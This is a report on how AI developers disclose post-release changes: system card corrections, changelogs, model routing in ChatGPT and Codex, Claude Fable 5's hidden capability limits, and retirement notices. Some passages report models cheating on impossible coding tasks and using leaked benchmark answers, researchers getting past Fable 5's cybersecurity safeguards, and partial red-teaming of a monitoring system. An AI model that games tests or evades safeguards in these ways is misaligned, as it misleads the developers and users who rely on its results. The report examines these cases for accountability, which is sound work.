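GPT-5.5 Instant originally had its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated May 4. OpenAI included scores for its two updates in the August card for GPT-5.6, as a baseline for the models replacing GPT-5.5 Instant. By then the May update was ten weeks old. The table gives some of these scores, which measure the share of acceptable answers to deliberately difficult prompts.

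| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |

OpenAI announced the May update as an improvement in style, but the failure rate for sexual content involving minors also fell from 17.1% to 0.9%, a much more important change than shorter answers. That rate rose to 6.1% with the June update. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) summarises the June update as better goal detection, more attention to context, and improved shopping and local results. The June update also reduced the share of unacceptable messages on self-harm from 14.8% to 3.3%.

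OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters that protect ChatGPT users. It does not give sample sizes, so chance may explain the smaller changes in the results, though probably not the largest. Someone who read only the release notes would have missed the improvements and the possible regressions.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a statistically significant regression on self-harm compared with the June update, with the share of unacceptable messages rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. It launched the model anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

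In April 2025, OpenAI had also trusted a live experiment over a warning from another source. In the later experiment, it looked for bad responses instead of counting thumbs-up clicks, and it disclosed the conflicting evidence on launch day. However, conversations about self-harm make up a small share of traffic, so a short experiment could miss a real increase in bad responses.

OpenAI has covered at least one more update of this kind since the August card. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for the October 29, 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get as GPT-6. The date matches that of the release note in which OpenAI promised those users less flattering language.

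### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On May 14, 2025, twelve days after its long account of the sycophancy failure, OpenAI opened a web page called the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). OpenAI explained that system cards describe safety at launch, while the hub would let it share safety results "on an ongoing basis". The company promised periodic updates but set no schedule.

Visitors could compare models on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and following the right instructions when several conflict, but not on sycophancy.

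It is unclear how long OpenAI kept the hub current. One copy of the page still lists the hub's opening date as its last update. An undated tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, mentions the test SimpleQA Verified, which is missing from that copy. This suggests that OpenAI revised the hub at least once. In October 2025, OpenAI still counted the hub among its transparency measures. By late November 2026, it was sharing deployed models' evaluation results on its Deployment safety page. That page lists cards and addenda by title, so readers have to open several documents to make the comparisons that the hub offered in one place.

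### Which results apply today?

A single addendum is fairly easy to follow. For Claude Opus 4.1, readers need both the addendum and the original system card, and Anthropic makes clear which tests it reran and which are covered only in the original card.

Changes to GPT-6 Luna are harder to follow. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added Luna's results as an appendix to a different model's card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Deployment safety page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as well as the October 29 addendum. Readers cannot tell from the titles which September results still hold.

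OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are often not comparable because its policies, graders and test data change. When it includes an older model for comparison, it uses the latest version of that model. The GPT-5.3 Instant column in the August 2026 card therefore presumably describes the model after its March 16 update, but the heading has no date. Product names can also cover more than one version. After August 6, "GPT-5.6 Sol" was one version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so OpenAI labeled them "August" and "July" to tell them apart.

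The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log at the top. In September 2026, OpenAI used it to record clarifications, a correction and new appendices, including one for dots, its new always-on agent product. OpenAI also noted that it had revised some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can see what changed and when, but they still have to look in two places for Astra's alignment results.

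*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a Hazard-Aware System Card that a developer would revise with every release. Each card must include a description of the whole system, including model versions; a log of known hazards and the safeguards against them; and a list of problems fixed in the current version. Each hazard would get an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, similar to the numbers that software companies use for security flaws. The developer's software would generate the card in a format that other programs can read. A customer could then automatically block a release whose card lists a hazard without stating what the developer has done about it.

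The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary health chatbot:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 1, 2025 | First public release |
| 1.2 | June 15, 2025 | Faster responses; "No safety components were affected" |
| 1.3 | July 23, 2025 | Fix for hazard ASH-2025-0142 |

Users can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer adjusts a safeguard, adds a line to the system prompt and lists every part of the card that it has updated. Readers can see immediately which version is current, and the numbering shows that the history has no entry for version 1.1. They could not detect that gap in a series of undated or unnumbered notes.

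The example still leaves out test results. The entry for version 1.3 describes the fix but not how well it works, and it links to an internal incident report. The reassurance about version 1.2 is also weaker than it looks, because a change to one part of a system can affect behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code, for instance, were meant to shorten answers but also made its work worse. A developer would have to rerun the safety tests to know that a change made for speed had not affected safety.

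Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer three likely objections to disclosure. They argue that companies can protect trade secrets and still disclose the information customers need. A company would avoid helping attackers by describing hazards in general terms and sharing the exact prompts and filter settings only with trusted parties. Automation would reduce the work of disclosure, although it is better suited to recording version numbers than to judging whether an answer is harmful.

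The identifiers are a harder problem. No central body exists to assign them, so each company would number its own hazards, which the paper concedes could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. Each company would also decide what counts as a hazard. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before April 2025, so it might well have left sycophancy off its list.

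## Corrections to published system cards

Developers also edit system cards after publishing them. An edit can fix a typo, correct a result, reinterpret an unchanged result, or describe a change to the deployed system. Only the last kind of edit means that users are getting a different system, but a corrected result can matter more to someone who chose the model because of the original result.

Anthropic's edits are the easiest to follow because the company puts a dated changelog just after the title page. The table sorts edits from seven of its system cards: those for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026).

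| Kind of edit | Card | Date | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographical | Sonnet 4.5 | October 10, 2025 | First author's name in a citation |
| Typographical | Opus 4.6 | February 6, 2026 | Capital letters in footnotes |
| Typographical | Mythos Preview | April 8, 2026 | Two misspelled model names |
| Corrected result | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2, 2025 | Cheating rates on impossible coding tasks |
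| Corrected result | Opus 4.6 | February 10 to March 6, 2026 | Four scores, each lower by less than a quarter of a point |
| Corrected result | Sonnet 4.6 | March 6, 2026 | Two scores, lower by 0.71 and 0.55 points |
| Corrected result | Mythos Preview | April 8, 2026 | A quotation from the wrong model; an outside group's findings |
| Changed interpretation | Opus 4.6 | February 10, 2026 | Narrower wording of a promise |
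| Changed interpretation | Opus 4.8 | June 3, 2026 | "A 1M token limit" becomes "an unlimited token budget" |
| Deployed system | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 11, 2026 | New behaviour of a safeguard |

Trivial and serious edits often appear in the same update. When Anthropic updated the system card to describe Fable 5's new safeguard, it also changed "behaviour" to "behavior" throughout.

### The wrong figures for Claude 4

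The most serious correction concerns Anthropic's Claude Code Impossible Tasks evaluation. Each task has a hidden flaw, such as a bug in one of the tests that the code must pass, so the model can either say it can't complete the task or cheat. Anthropic measures how often the model cheats, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that forbids cheating and asks the model to report unreasonable tasks.

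| Cheating rate | Published in May 2025 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, ordinary prompt | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, told not to cheat | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, ordinary prompt | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, told not to cheat | 10% | 7% |

Anthropic published the correct rates on August 5, 2025, in its addendum for Opus 4.1, but did not correct the Claude 4 card until September 2, so for four weeks the two documents gave different rates for the same models. Anthropic attributed the small changes under the ordinary prompt to a larger sample. It called the 5% figure an error but did not explain how it happened.

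The correction reverses a comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Telling the model not to cheat cut cheating by a factor of 9.4 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4 in the old figures, and by 2.7 and 7.3 in the new ones. Anthropic updated the numbers in the table and added a footnote, but in the caption it still describes Opus 4 as the best performer when told not to cheat, with a reduction of "over 9×", and suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. A company that relied on the caption could choose Opus 4, which cheats nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4 under that instruction.

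The summary figure for Opus 4 also looks out of date. In both versions of the card, Anthropic reports that hard-coding, a common form of cheating, fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated these averages, but averaging the six cheating rates for each model in the original table gives similar reductions of 68% and 70%. The corrected table gives 61% and 69%, so the Opus 4 figure should probably be lower. Anthropic's broader claim still holds, since Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 80% of the impossible tasks even when told not to.

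The August addendum contains a second correction to the Claude 4 card. Anthropic had shown the wrong scores for two criteria in a test of whether a model could help someone evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. When Anthropic fixed the coding figures in September, it did not list the biology error in the Claude 4 changelog, so someone who read only that card would not have learned of it.

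### Smaller corrections with better explanations

Anthropic explained its 2026 score changes more fully. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but a model can cheat by finding leaked answers. After improving its software for detecting this, Anthropic found three more answers that Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways, and lowered the model's best score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Sonnet 4.6, it found nine such answers and lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

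Readers can check this arithmetic by calculating the number of questions on the test. If three answers are worth 0.24 points, the test has about 1,250 questions. If nine are worth 0.71 points, it has about 1,270, and rounding accounts for the difference.

The 83.73% score may be slightly too low, because Anthropic marked the three Opus 4.6 answers wrong without letting the model try again. When several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together on the test, Anthropic found 11 suspect answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setting, so its results for other settings may still include some leaked answers.

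All six of the score corrections for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 went against Anthropic's own models. They were too small to affect most customers' choices. Readers can judge this for themselves because Anthropic gave the old score, the new score and usually the reason for the change.

### Edits that change the meaning

Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 system card to say that the token budget for tests in its section on multi-agent systems was unlimited. The card had originally described a limit of one million tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a larger budget lets it do more work on a problem. A customer who set a limit of one million and got worse results than the card reported might have blamed their own software.

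Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card within a day of publishing it on April 7, 2026. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of the group's report. The changelog entry doesn't describe the findings before or after the correction. Readers need outside groups' findings partly as a check on the developer, so this entry should have included both versions.

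Two days later, Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document about the same model, to clarify that its red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. This edit did not require any change to the test results, but it made them weaker evidence that the full system would catch a misbehaving model.

A correction can also narrow a commitment. The Opus 4.6 card originally said that Anthropic was committed to producing sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" and explained that it was restoring the wording of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, which readers can check by comparing the two cards. If so, the edit corrected an error, but it still left anyone who had relied on the first wording with a promise that covered fewer models.

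### When the safeguards changed too

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard against requests to help develop the most advanced language models. Anthropic explained in the original system card that the safeguard would make Claude less effective at this work. Willison quoted Anthropic's warning that such safeguards "will not be visible to the user" in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable 5 also would not pass these requests to another model.

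Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days. By June 11, a request that triggered it would fall back to an Opus model, and people using Anthropic's apps would get a notice. Anthropic rewrote the card to match and listed the changed sections. It kept its discussion of how the first version of the safeguard might affect Claude's welfare, but labeled it as applying to that version.

Anthropic deleted a footnote from the section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. The footnote discussed the alignment of models that had the first version of a safeguard, which secretly limited help with such research. Anthropic said the footnote was no longer relevant, but it was still relevant to anyone asking what Anthropic had thought about that safeguard. It would have been better to keep the footnote with a label, as Anthropic did with the welfare discussion.

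### Corrections by xAI and OpenAI

xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) that it had used only English prompts for the refusal results in previous cards. xAI tests whether Grok refuses harmful requests with several thousand prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Arabic, so the earlier scores were no evidence of safety in the other five languages. xAI announced the correction in a new model's card, where people who had relied on the older ones might never look.

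xAI published its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, and five days later added a changelog entry listing corrected results on four tests, including one on self-harm and MASK, a test of honesty. The entry doesn't give the old scores or the reasons for the corrections, so readers cannot tell from it whether the corrections made Grok look safer or less safe, or by how much. In the same revision, xAI added results from new tests and moved another test to harder tasks, so readers also need the August 12 copy to separate corrections from additions.

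OpenAI's notices also vary. Its GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log that includes a correction, while its note about the revised GPT-5.5 card is one sentence long.

### How outsiders find unmarked edits

A changelog contains only the edits the developer chose to list. Finding other edits requires an older copy of the document. Tracking services save copies at intervals and calculate a hash, a string of characters that changes when any part of the file changes, for each one. If the hash changes but the developer has added no changelog entry, the edit is unmarked. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the service then has to extract the text from both files and compare it.

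This comparison can make a small edit look much larger than it is. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) compares copies from July 8 and July 14, 2026, and counts one added sentence, one removed sentence and 251 modified ones. Most of the modifications concerned spacing, punctuation or page numbers. The main addition was a changelog, in which Anthropic recorded a July 10 update to the section on BrowseComp. Readers can't inspect the 251 changes on the site because ConductAtlas does not offer text comparisons for PDFs.

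Adding a changelog can produce many of the differences that comparison software reports, because it can shift page numbers. The chapter on cheating begins on page 74 of Anthropic's original Claude 4 card and on page 75 of the corrected version. Software may count every line with a new page number as modified, while the change from 5% to 19% affects only one table cell. A more useful tracker would ignore page numbers and spacing, and highlight changes to digits and to important qualifiers such as "frontier".

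Trackers are also imprecise about dates. ConductAtlas gives July 14 as the effective date of the Sonnet 5 edit, but that is only when its software detected the new file. The Decoder had already reported, in a July 1 update to *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026), that Anthropic had sent it a corrected BrowseComp result, which put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8. That was nine days before the date in the card's changelog. Anthropic (2026) keeps a separate changelog for its Sonnet 5 launch post, where it recorded a pricing change in August.

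Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed earlier versions of developers' documents using Internet Archive copies from twelve, six, three and one months before their scoring date. That works for policies that last for months, but it could easily miss text as short-lived as the Mythos Preview quotation, which Anthropic removed after a day. An unofficial archive keeps Anthropic's cards, including their changelogs, as plain text, which is easier to compare than PDFs.

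### What journals do differently

A scholarly journal normally publishes a correction as a separate, dated notice that identifies the original article and explains the error. The article's web page links to the notice. Journals often fix harmless typos without a notice, and they may retract an article if an error undermines its main findings.

Anthropic's BrowseComp entries come close to this standard. Its Claude 4 correction falls short because it doesn't say whether the card's conclusions still hold, as journal corrections commonly do. Checking that would have exposed the outdated caption. System card changelogs also have no clear way to mark how serious an error is, so a reversed safety comparison can appear in the same list as a misplaced semicolon. Developers can be faster than journals, however. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card in a day, while journal corrections often take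 months.

Journals also try to warn people who open an outdated version. Anthropic has left an earlier copy of the Opus 4.6 card online at a separate address, which lets readers compare versions. The original Claude 4 card is also still online, and its table lists Opus 4's cheating rate as 5% without the footnote that corrects it.

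## Telling users which model answers them

A system card is of little use to people who don't know which model wrote their answer, and that model can change without a new release. If the developer retrains the router that picks a model for each message, or adds a condition for switching to a fallback model, the same question may then go to a different model, even though each model's weights and name are unchanged.

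A developer can tell users which model answers them through a document they can look up, the launch announcement, or a notice beside the answer.

### GPT-5 as a "unified system"

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model handled further questions. The system card gave the models separate names, including gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. According to Fortune (2025), Altman presented the router to journalists before the launch as a solution to ChatGPT's confusing list of models.

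OpenAI therefore disclosed automatic switching clearly from the start, and said that it continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. Continuous training makes changes hard to date, because the router can gradually start sorting questions differently without a release to announce. User preference had contributed to the sycophancy failure in April, and a router that learned mainly from preference might send people to the model they liked better even when the other was more accurate. Including correctness should reduce that risk, but the launch post gives no figure for how often the router chose well.

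### Launch day

GPT-5's router broke on the first day. In an August 8 post on X, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

An example with invented numbers shows why a broken router could have this effect. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard. The fast model correctly answers 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, while the reasoning model correctly answers 85% of the hard ones. A working router sends easy questions to the fast model and hard ones to the reasoning model, so ChatGPT answers 76 + 17 = 93 correctly. If everything goes to the fast model, it answers 76 + 10 = 86 correctly. The overall drop is modest, but someone who asks only hard questions would see the success rate fall from 85% to 50% under the same model name.

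In the same post, Altman announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. GPT-5 therefore changed on its second day without any new model. Altman did not say how many questions the fault had affected or how OpenAI had tested the new boundary, and OpenAI's model release notes mention neither the fault nor the adjustment. The fault may not explain every complaint. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributes some of the disappointment to the high expectations that AI companies had created.

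The launch also replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5 for all signed-in users. Willison pointed out at the time that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. OpenAI also assigned existing chats to new models. Chats with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 would open in GPT-5, chats with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking, and chats with o3-pro in GPT-5 Pro.

Many users objected. On Reddit, people compared the loss of GPT-4o to losing a close friend or loved one, while others complained that GPT-5's answers were too short, according to a Verge article copied by Techyes. The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. On August 12, GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users. A new setting, on by default, also gave them back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, VentureBeat reported.

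Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, conceded that OpenAI had been wrong not to keep the model available for a time. Turley told The Verge that users would get "a heads up on when and how" any retirement would happen, as business customers already did. Neither of them specified a number of days, so users had no agreed minimum to hold OpenAI to when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

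Altman had also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The Decoder reported that within a week, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and could see which model had written a reply by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. This helped people who already suspected a switch and knew where to look.

### Routing sensitive conversations

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would "soon" send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models* explains that the company chose these models because they take longer and apply safety rules more carefully, which matters in a crisis.

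Users discovered on September 27 that the routing had begun. ChatGPT's telemetry, the technical data that the app exchanges with OpenAI's servers, showed that some of their messages were going to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. This account comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* by lex-au, an independent author who is openly critical of OpenAI, but Turley confirmed the main point the next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison, he said that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router worked message by message and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

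The Decoder noticed that this was much broader than the "acute distress" OpenAI had announced earlier. Someone writing a short story about grief, for example, is dealing with an emotional topic but may not be in distress. OpenAI had disclosed only a plan for a narrower feature, with no start date, so the switch began as a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense.

Paying users complained that they could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched models. One called the model menu "basically UI theater", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Other people welcomed the extra protection, while some thought OpenAI was treating adults like children. The company gave itself 120 days to improve the system, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, a repost of TechCrunch's report. A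 clear label on each rerouted answer would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not the objection that OpenAI was overriding adults' choices.

OpenAI told users to ask ChatGPT which model was active, but its answers are unreliable. By mid-October, an OpenAI help article warned that a model's statements about its own identity "can be mistaken or generic" and told users to rely instead on the note "Used GPT-5" under a reply. A participant quoted the article in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum discussion started by Diana (2025). Another participant complained that the mobile app did not show the note and that the desktop version showed it only when users hovered over a small icon.

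Diana's complaint shows why the label matters. Diana scored GPT-4o's fiction on seven qualities, such as subtext and rhythm, and found that the total fell from 14 out of 14 to 4 out of 14 around October 9. The scores are one person's judgement. Even if they are fair, GPT-4o might have changed, or GPT-5 might have written the later passages. Diana could have told these explanations apart by recording the label on every reply, but the post does not mention any labels. Some participants suspected that OpenAI was rerouting ordinary prompts to save money. The label could not have settled that, because users would see the same label if a safety router had misclassified a harmless prompt.

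The October 3 entry was the first in OpenAI's model release notes to mention this routing. The switch to the retrained GPT-5 Instant applied to users who had selected "GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model". The entry did not name GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is a non-reasoning model, so people who had chosen it could still get an answer from GPT-5. OpenAI also repeated that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

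### Later changes to automatic switching

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from Free and Go users to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI disclosed the change in its ChatGPT release notes, where Wired spotted it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described the removal as quiet and said it affected hundreds of millions of people. Four months earlier, OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as a system that knew when to think longer.

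Users could learn of this change only from the release note. A label beside the answer would have correctly named GPT-5.2 Instant, but it would not have shown that the old router would have sent the question to a stronger model.

In March 2026, OpenAI reduced the main menu for paying users to Instant, Thinking and Pro. It moved the Auto option to a separate settings panel and renamed it "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of the release note. The new name describes the setting better than "Auto" did. Paying users who reached their limit got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. Enterprise customers could also make it the default for Auto routing, so an employee's answers might come from a smaller model because of a decision that only the employer could disclose.

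OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar problem in February 2026. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed slower, different responses, turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The subscriber described this on the forum Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) and suspected that OpenAI's new checks for risky cybersecurity work were the cause. A message from OpenAI, quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, supports that explanation. The checks were already rerouting people, and OpenAI wrote that it planned to add notifications to Codex to tell them when this happened.

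OpenAI planned a different approach for companies that called GPT-5.3-Codex through the API. If OpenAI suspended their access over suspicious cybersecurity activity, their requests would return an error that identified the cybersecurity policy. An error is more disruptive than an answer from an older model, but a programmer can't mistake it for the output of the model they requested.

Some apparent switches have no public explanation. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a ChatGPT user reported selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking but getting every reply from GPT-5.4 Thinking since April 29, 2026, on all devices. OpenAI's support staff passed the case to specialists, but the user had received no explanation by the time of a follow-up post. This single report doesn't show whether other users had the same problem.

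### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic told users about most of the switching between models in Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved partners could use. Anthropic gave the version with extra safeguards its own name, and did so again with Fable 5.1 in September. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

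The exception was the hidden safeguard against helping to build the most advanced language models, which covered work such as large-scale training systems and the design of AI chips. The original system card listed three methods that Anthropic might use to weaken Fable 5's answers:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.
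- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour.

A label naming the model would not have revealed any of this, because Fable 5 was writing the answers. A company comparing AI models on this kind of work would have concluded that Fable 5 was weak at it, when Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's performance.

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company expected the safeguard to work against the people most willing to break those terms.

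Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on particular customers could still be large. If the affected requests all came from 0.1% of organisations, and each of these sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. Anthropic gave no measurement of how much worse the weakened answers were, and customers could not check the estimate because the safeguard was invisible.

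Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but AI researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics of the policy included people who work on AI safety and usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else.

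Lambert argued in the Interconnects essay that a model that automatically becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests. That would answer the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection, since other researchers would still lose access to the best model for this work.

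Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to restrict rivals but considers the secrecy indefensible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz points out that far more than 0.03% of users would start to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often. Users' doubt is the strongest argument against a hidden safeguard. Nobody can rule out having triggered it, so users can't tell when to rephrase the question or use another model, as they could if it were visible.

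Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a longer statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users probing it for its limits. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and produce very few false alarms, which let the company launch sooner. Anthropic switched to the visible fallback, with a reason for each refusal on the API, and warned that this version would flag more harmless requests.

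The warning shows that openness had a real downside, since more people would lose access to Fable 5 for legitimate work, though they would at least know about it. Lambert welcomed the change but did not think it had fully restored trust. Mowshowitz gave the reversal top marks and the explanation a B-, because Anthropic had not taken enough responsibility for the error or explained how it happened.

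### The new classifier of June 30

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, announced that the government had lifted the controls and that Fable 5 would return the next day with an improved classifier.

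Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It promised to notify users whenever the classifier blocked a request and to send that request to Opus 4.8. It also admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The post gives the reason for the change, a date, a result and a known limitation, which is more than most release notes contain.

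The 99% figure measures Fable 5's resistance to only one technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested. The post also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it includes none of their results.

Most users would have learned more from a false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 coding requests are harmful. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would interrupt about 1,000 of them, and one that wrongly flags 2% would interrupt about 2,000. Anthropic gave no such rate in June. Its August post on biology gave a figure for harmless questions but none for harmful ones.

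### Document, launch and moment of use

| Change | In a document | At launch | At the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's automatic switching | System card names the models | Launch post describes the router | Model name on hovering, within a week |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | Advance notice, for acute distress only | None until users found it | On asking; a label by October |
| Fable 5's fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology | System card | Launch post | Notice every time |
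| Fable 5's limits on AI development | A paragraph in the system card | Not among the fallbacks in the launch post | None at first; a notice after the reversal |

Documents have room for reasons and estimates, and the Fable 5 card contained both. Outsiders might never have learned of the safeguard without the card's paragraph about it. But the disclosure worked only because a few specialists with large audiences read a very long document quickly. Most customers would have relied on the launch post.

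A launch announcement reaches many more people, but it describes how the developer expects the system to work. OpenAI's August 7 announcement explained GPT-5's router clearly, but the router was not working for part of that day. An announcement also goes out of date, as this one did for Free and Go users in December.

Only a notice at the moment of use lets people act on a particular answer, for example by asking again elsewhere or leaving the result out of a comparison. The notice works best when it appears automatically and covers weakened answers as well as changes of model. Anthropic has shown that such notices are practical, although they also help people probing a safeguard's limits. A short notice can't include how often the safeguard triggers or is wrong, but it could link to a dated page with those figures.

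## Retirement notices for deployed models

Retirement is usually permanent. A useful notice gives the date, the reason, the recommended replacement, any known differences between the two models, and any exceptions.

The word "deprecated" can mislead because companies use it differently. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. For Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, the deprecation date is the day new customers lose access. In GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), it is the day GitHub removes the model entirely from Copilot, its coding assistant.

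### What happens on the retirement date

On the Claude API, a request for a retired model returns an error. Other services use automatic migration, which sends the request to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, which hosts other developers' models, does this for older versions of Meta's Llama. An error stops a customer's software, but the customer finds out at once. After an automatic migration, the software keeps running, and its answers may change without anyone noticing.

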